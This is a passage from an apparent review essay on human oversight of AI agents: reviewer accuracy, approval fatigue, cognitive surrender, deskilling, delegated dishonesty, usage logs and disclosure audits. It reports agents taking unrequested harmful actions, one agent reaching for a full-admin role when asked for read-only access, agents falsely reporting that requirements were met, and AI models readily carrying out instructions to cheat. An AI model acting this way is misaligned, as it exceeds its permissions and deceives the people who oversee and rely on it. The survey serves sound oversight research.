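Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, a difference of 41 seconds (SD about 62 seconds, g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9 percent with the old display to 77.1 percent with the new one (g = 0.18). When participants mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was also higher with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64 (g = 0.85).

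The small gain in accuracy, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, came from participants accepting two more right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

A study of twelve participants can show what kinds of mistakes people make and why, but it is too small to measure the size of an effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the results are compatible with anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for the time saved, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero, and it is based on just 11 missed errors with each display. The rise in false confidence is concerning, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

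A larger experiment had more favourable results for fuller records. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the requests were unsafe because they broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient was approved and the filename looked ordinary, so a reviewer could recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

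Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
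| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

In this experiment, reviewers who saw more information understood more and approved far fewer unsafe requests, although they took about twice as long and found the work more demanding. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the log, because the display that added it also reminded reviewers of the user's restriction. Reorganising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the reorganised display.

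Differences in what reviewers had to do may explain why the two sets of results differ. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the tasks had at most 12 steps, and anyone with the log also had a stated rule to check it against. Magentic-UI's users faced long records and often had to decide what counted as a mistake. Showing more steps helps reviewers who know what they are looking for and can find it, but when reviewers have no clear question, a long record may only reassure them that the agent has been working.

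The ticks may also have contributed to the false confidence in the Microsoft study. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The reorganised display in the other experiment showed what the action would do but left reviewers to judge whether it was allowed. Reviewers who used that display had confidence that matched their accuracy slightly better than reviewers who used the log. Reviewers have less reason to judge for themselves when the interface gives them a verdict, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the ticks were responsible.

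### Supervising compared with doing the task

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared supervising an AI agent with doing tasks alone. The experiment had 22 participants and 16 web tasks, including shopping. Each website contained a *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates users, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator and could pause the recording or reject the agent's actions.

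People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an AI agent than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. When settings were preselected against their interests, for example, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33 percent to 80 percent with supervision. But people also noticed less when supervising. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. One participant explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

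This is direct evidence that delegation can improve the outcome while reducing what people notice. Some of the improvement came from caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided a trap they had not identified. The fall in awareness was modest and was measured by people's own reports. Participants also watched a recording, which gave them less opportunity to explore a page than a live browser would have.

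Supervisors might understand a task better if they checked it in smaller portions. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that errors accumulate in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). They built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work after it.

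In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking during the task instead of once at the end cut the average completion time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29 percent when the agent made its error early, but the checks added 4.5 percent to the time when the error came late. Each check also took 38 percent less time, since people had only the latest steps to consider, and 81 percent of them preferred checking during the task. The experiment measured time, so it doesn't show whether people missed fewer errors.

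People may also want to preview an agent's actions for reasons other than catching mistakes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 students delegated five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Their trust fell most in the email task, where other people could see the action and the students couldn't undo it.

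Few experiments of this kind exist outside programming, and most are small. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes research on oversight as either largely conceptual or focused on mostly artificial checking tasks. In real work, the person and the agents may also correct each other. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces the errors in three experiments conducted by a human and a team of AI agents. In 18, 8 and 18 percent of all corrections, respectively, the human caught an error that another team member had introduced. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense. In the third experiment, the human said that no data had been collected, and the lead agent corrected this after checking the files on disk. The record includes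 only errors that someone caught, so it can't show how many the whole team missed.

### Replacing the human reviewer

If people often approve things they haven't understood, an automated reviewer might do better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this idea with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

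The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different testers. The drop is evidence of fatigue only if those who saw the command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early.

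The testers would have added very little to the automated check. It let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of them. Combining the two sets of refusals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers stopped about 5 percent of the commands the check missed, compared with 13.6 percent of the full set, so they and the check seem to have found some of the same commands hard to recognise. Catalini and colleagues describe this problem of shared blind spots for pairs of AI systems. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than one who had to approve everything, but the test did not measure that.

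Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a specially built environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a destroyed file. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the test concerned dangerous commands. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100 percent. These are good reasons to doubt that the exact figure of 13.6 percent would apply elsewhere, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the check outperformed the testers, because the gap was so large and people also approve nearly all such requests in ordinary use.

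Dangerous requests were also much rarer in this test than in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were unsafe and reviewers refused 45 percent of those even with the barest display. The tasks differ too much for rarity to explain the whole gap. But people who expect errors probably look harder for them, so supervisors would pay less attention to agents that make fewer mistakes, and experiments with many planted errors are likely to overestimate the missed-error model's *d*, the chance of noticing an error.

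Replacing the reviewer can therefore make an agent safer while its user sees less of what it does. How much understanding the user loses depends on how much they learned from the approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading loses little when the requests stop. But a request that someone reads and refuses can reveal what the agent was about to do. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit, but had at least learned that there was something to worry about. If an automated check refuses the command and the agent finds a safer route, the work may go well without the user learning what the agent first tried.

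A company could keep some of this information by giving users a short report of blocked commands, without asking them to approve every routine command. Users will still need to understand some of the agent's work, because Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may be less tired during those reviews than someone who has already approved fifty routine commands, but also less practiced at reading what the agent proposes to do.

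## Experiments on judgement, skill and honesty under delegation

Delegation may also change how people reason, what they learn and how honestly they behave, even when they are not supervising anything. Most experiments on these effects use a chatbot that gives answers or a simple program that follows instructions, so applying their results to AI agents requires some inference. But several had hundreds or thousands of participants, many more than the experiments on supervision.

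### Accepting wrong answers

An early field experiment suggested that a better AI can make professionals less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. He gave some of them recommendations from an AI whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the CVs and more often simply accepted the AI's recommendation.

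*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people use a tool to help with reasoning they still do themselves. Participants in their three experiments tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

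The first experiment had 359 participants. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

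| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The gap between right and wrong advice in the first experiment is large, with a *Cohen's h* (a measure of the difference between two percentages) of 0.81.

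The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many people would have given anyway, since those who worked alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, the whole fall came from the 52.8 percent of puzzles on which they did. Wrong advice would then have lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

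The same results imply that the chatbot helped on average, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, while people working alone solved 46 percent. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is the better judge.

More worryingly, people with the chatbot were 77 percent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it (Hedges' g = 0.54). Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so they had little idea of when to believe its answers.

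In the third experiment, which tested a remedy, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20 percent for the others. But the reward and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. With wrong advice, they still did 19 points worse than without the chatbot, compared with 12 points worse for those who got neither. The no-chatbot figures come from one puzzle per person, so the size of each gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. Feedback may have worked partly by revealing that the chatbot was often wrong, and people outside a laboratory are rarely corrected so quickly.

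In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47 to 33 percent. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot regularly still solved 71 percent of puzzles when it was right, but only 12 percent when it was wrong. Across all three experiments and a small online sample, 1,372 people in total, those who trusted AI more were more easily misled, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less easily misled.

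Shaw and Nave present AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, who favour a rival theory, argue in *Before You Think* (2026) that Shaw and Nave's theory faces significant challenges as it stands. The experimental results don't depend on which theory is right.

People who know a subject well may be much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who teamed up with AI agents in 24 competitive matches. The players could hand a question to an agent without seeing its answer, or look at its suggestion and decide whether to use it. They relied on misleading suggestions only 1.5 percent of the time and missed 3.7 percent of their chances to use correct ones. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. Unlike most of the puzzle solvers, these players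 could check the answers against their own knowledge and strongly wanted to win.

### Learning less while getting the work done

Accepting an AI's work once can have little lasting effect, but the person may miss a chance to learn by doing the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks with the library and then took a quiz on it without AI.

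The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who hadn't. This is a fairly large effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.74, on much the same scale as Hedges' g). They weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

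Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and some errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. The biggest difference in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when they supervise an AI programmer. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

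Quiz scores seemed to depend greatly on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65 percent. Retyping the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it but didn't noticeably improve scores, so extra effort helped only if it went into understanding the code.

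Two people are too few to show that asking for explanations solves the problem. The programmers chose their own way of working, and those who asked more questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so nobody had much reason to learn a library they might never use again, though programmers with a deadline at work are under similar pressure. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less human participation. That seems likely, but their trial tested only a chat assistant.

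### Doctors working without their usual AI

The programming trial concerns people who failed to acquire a skill. Bainbridge predicted that people would also lose skills they already had, and a colonoscopy study provides some recent evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used AI found adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer, when they worked without it. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025), the study took place in Poland, covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies and involved experienced staff.

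Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. Several months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

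This study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI, so the fall in detection has several possible explanations besides lost skill. Once AI was available, doctors may have used it more for some kinds of patients than others, so the patients examined without it might have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age or sex. Workloads or staffing may have changed over the same months. Doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention without the AI's prompts, in which case they might recover within days. Romańczyk told the reporter Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. A comparison with hospitals that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

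The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study a "reassuring signal". Many trials have also found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is running. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas even as its doctors became worse at finding them without it. Its patients would benefit until the software failed or someone had to judge whether it was missing something.

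### Asking a machine to cheat without saying so

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether delegation makes people less honest. Each participant saw ten rolls of a die and reported them, earning one cent for a one, two for a two and so on. An honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes would have earned 60, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

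In the first experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. A last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75 percent with written rules, 50 percent with examples and 12 to 16 percent with the dial. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures.

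Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by *moral cost*, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has stated the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has expressed only a wish for more money and left the program to determine which rolls to misreport. The person turning the dial never has to decide on a particular lie, or even picture one. Such a vague instruction makes it easy not to consider what the program will do, though the person could probably work it out if they tried. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common expectations were accurate.

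Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. The design of the dial may also have exaggerated the drop. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time, about as often as the participants were. The main findings held with different labels on the dial and in an analysis based on the size of the reported rolls. Still, some people who picked a middle setting may have been unsure what to do rather than intending to cheat a little.

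People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and experiments with such instructions found smaller effects. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. By their own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a similar experiment on tax, however, people told machines to declare 82.9 percent of income on average, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they told human agents to declare.

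The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Across the die-roll and tax experiments, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may no longer hold. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most models.

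A human agent who refuses an instruction also warns the person who gave it that something is wrong. If a machine carries out the instruction, that person loses a reason to reconsider, much as Norman's captain lost the first officer's remark about the controls.

### Handing over a moral choice

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. They offered participants a choice between donating either $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, to an AI in some groups and to another participant in others. Anyone who delegated knew they would never learn which charity got the money.

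In the first experiment, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7 percent when it was a person. In the second, with broader German and American samples, the figures were 28 percent for an AI and 18 percent for a person. By contrast, people in earlier research disliked machines making moral decisions. That research often asked about hypothetical cases, whereas Hüholt and Szech gave people a real decision that they might prefer to avoid. In both experiments, most people still made the decision themselves, whether the delegate was an AI or a person.

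People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and another 0.24 points lower if the delegate was an AI. This doesn't prove that delegating made them feel less responsible, because people who felt less responsible to start with may have been more willing to delegate.

Hüholt and Szech have better evidence that people adjust their opinion of an AI to suit themselves, because the researchers chose at random whether the donation was real or hypothetical. People who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 when it was hypothetical; d = 0.17) and delegated to it more often (30 percent compared with 26 percent). People who could delegate only to a human didn't rate AI any higher when the donation was real, and they delegated less. The researchers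 think that people talked themselves into believing in the AI so that they could hand over the decision. The effect is small, but the researchers had told participants nothing about how good the AI was, so participants had little other reason to rate it higher.

Feeling responsible may not be enough to make people act. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on drivers of self-driving vehicles. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over. Drivers generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to retake control if something went wrong.

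### When delegation makes people more generous

Delegation can also help people stick to a good intention. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, each member of a group starts with some money and can pay part of it into a common fund over several rounds. If the fund reaches a target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they risk losing it all. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had groups of six play with a 90 percent risk of loss. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each person picked a ready-made program to play for them. The researchers suggest that a program works as a *commitment device* because people choose it with the common goal in mind and can't change it later out of anger or temptation. However,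 the experiment had so few groups that two more successes among those playing for themselves would have almost closed the gap.

A larger experiment gave a more mixed result. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, divided 460 people into 115 groups of four. Each person had 40 coins and ten rounds in which to contribute, and the group needed 80 coins to avoid a 50 percent risk of losing the rest. Someone who contributed a fair share of 20 coins would keep 20 if the group succeeded. If everyone contributed nothing, each person would have an even chance of keeping all 40, so the expected payoff was the same.

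Some participants chose their contribution in each round, while others set up a program that responded to the group's earlier contributions and the total in the fund. People who delegated contributed in more rounds. When the only options were to pay 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups that delegated also paid in more overall. When people could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, delegation made no significant difference to the total, and groups that delegated reached the target less often than groups that played for themselves, 91 percent of which succeeded.

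The groups that delegated had trouble hitting the target exactly. With three options, they paid an average of 92 coins in the first game, 12 more than they needed. When they could reprogram before a second game, they paid less, but their average fell just below the required 80. Someone who plays in person can see in the last round that the group is two coins short and pay the difference, but a program will do so only if its owner foresaw the situation. Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, told his university, VUB, that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they design and set up their programs.

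These results are compatible with the die-roll experiments. Players who cheated on the die rolls gained without visibly hurting anyone else. Players in the collective-risk game could lose their own money if the group failed, and they had to specify how much to pay and when, which forced them to plan. Whether delegation makes people behave better or worse seems to depend on what they have to specify to the machine and on who bears the loss.

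### From an hour to several years

Shen and Tamkin measured learning after about an hour, but professional skills take months or years to develop, so we can't estimate the loss over a career by multiplying their result by the hours worked. A programmer who learns little about a library at first may learn it later when they have to fix a fault in it, or may give the fault to the AI as well. Small losses are more likely to add up if people never have to do the work themselves.

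Trust may also change with experience. Shaw and Nave observed people working on seven puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Someone who used such a chatbot every day would probably learn to avoid it. A chatbot that is nearly always right would do less harm per answer, but people might have stopped checking it by the time it made a serious mistake. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says the next step is to study people in medical, legal and educational settings.

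Short experiments also can't test Bainbridge's worry about later generations who never learn to do the work unaided. Every programmer in the Trio trial had at least a year's experience with Python, and the Polish endoscopists had been trained before AI arrived.

Records of how people use AI at work cover longer periods than controlled studies, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they come mostly from workers who are already skilled and don't show who is learning what. Controlled studies measure learning, but mostly among students and novices, and they don't follow people through years of ordinary work. A stronger study would randomly assign new staff to different amounts of AI assistance for a year or more, then test them both on doing the job alone and on finding mistakes in the AI's work, since someone might lose the first ability but keep enough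 of the second to supervise well.

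## Usage records and audits of AI agents

The share of developers who said they used AI agents rose from 31 percent in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 59 percent in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The companies that supply these agents can see what users approve, reject and interrupt while doing their own work over months. These records can show how closely people supervise an agent, but they are only weak evidence of how much people understand.

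### How much people hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, has some of the most detailed figures. At the time, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission before each action unless the user turned the requests off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

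The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. A small number of people were therefore leaving the agent alone for much longer. Because the rise was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed.

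A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to see who made the decisions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. A typical session had about four turns, so reading all of its output would have meant reading roughly 10,000 words.

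People who knew more about a task handed more of it over to the agent. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level and above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of cases, while others did so in 5 to 7 percent.

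This shows that heavy delegation and good understanding can go together, but not how delegation affects understanding, because the study compared different people and didn't test whether anyone's knowledge changed. Claude also rated each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely they gave directions, and precise directions may themselves let an agent work for longer.

The February study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It drew a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, each a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. About 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. The 73 percent is an upper limit, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't link one customer's calls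 into a session, so the study couldn't detect a series of harmless-looking steps that together did damage.

### From manual approval to automatic review

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests were probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve. The test in which paid professionals approved most of the dangerous commands they saw is better evidence that people approve requests without reading them. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

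Anthropic's engineers had already called the problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On August 14, the company made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A second AI system now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's systems. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

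In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an AI agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A check detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such actions occur in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

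The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses some dangerous commands. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file it reads.

The new default also affects how to interpret later usage figures. In February, a session without manual approval usually reflected a user's decision to trust the agent, but since August it may mean only that the user never changed the settings.

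Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic review mode, but Anthropic's reports don't cover its use. In *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), the software company JumpCloud reports that the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions fell from 40 to 25 percent in six months, while the share that let AI take such actions with no person involved rose from 11 to 26 percent. The direction of this change matches Anthropic's data, but its size may partly reflect which organisations responded each time. JumpCloud also has an interest in the finding because it sells tools for controlling access to company systems.

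### Have people abandoned oversight or moved it?

Anthropic interprets its figures as a change in how users supervise the agent, in which new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Several findings support this interpretation. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 percent of individual actions. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also describes developers who begin overseeing the agent when they configure it and plan its work.

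Other figures suggest that people supervise less. Experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption. The rise in interruptions may also be smaller than it looks, because it is measured per turn, not per action. If experienced users' turns contained 12 actions and new users' turns five, as in expert and novice sessions, experienced users would interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users about once. This comparison is only rough, because long experience with Claude Code isn't the same as expertise in a task. People were also involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. One would not expect this if people were saving their attention for the hardest work, although complex tasks aren't always riskier.

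At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because a better agent needs less correction or because people watch less closely when things go well.

People probably still supervise what the agent sets out to do, but have largely stopped supervising how it does it. Checking the plan misses mistakes made while carrying it out. In the fruit-fly analysis described earlier, the expected plan was sound, but the agent skipped a step. The usage records can't show how often this happens, because they count the times people stepped in, not the times they should have. Software is unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run the code and see if it works. In law or medicine, people who stop watching the steps may have no such test.

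### What outsiders can see

Regulators, customers and independent researchers usually have to rely on what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350. (The University of Cambridge's February announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave the figure as 198.) Information was missing for 135 of the 240 safety items, or 56 percent, compared with about 8 percent of the other items.

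Only four agents had their own *system card*, a document describing a system's risks and the tests its developer has run. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often relied on documents about the underlying model, which generally don't cover the tools, memory and permissions added to it.

The agents also varied in how much they let users see and control. Ten showed a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had none. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun. When businesses build their own agents on platforms such as HubSpot's, there may be no one who can see the whole system, because the platform's provider can't foresee every use and the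 business can't inspect the model.

The Index records what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or describe a stop button that doesn't work well. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. According to the AI Agent Index website, the information dates from the end of 2025, so some of these products will have changed.

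In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) checked whether 63 public documents explain how people can stop, correct or challenge an agent's actions. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the rest were technical guides, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The table shows how many documents described each feature clearly or partially.

| Feature | Clear | Partial |
|---|---:|---:|
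| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| Checking by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
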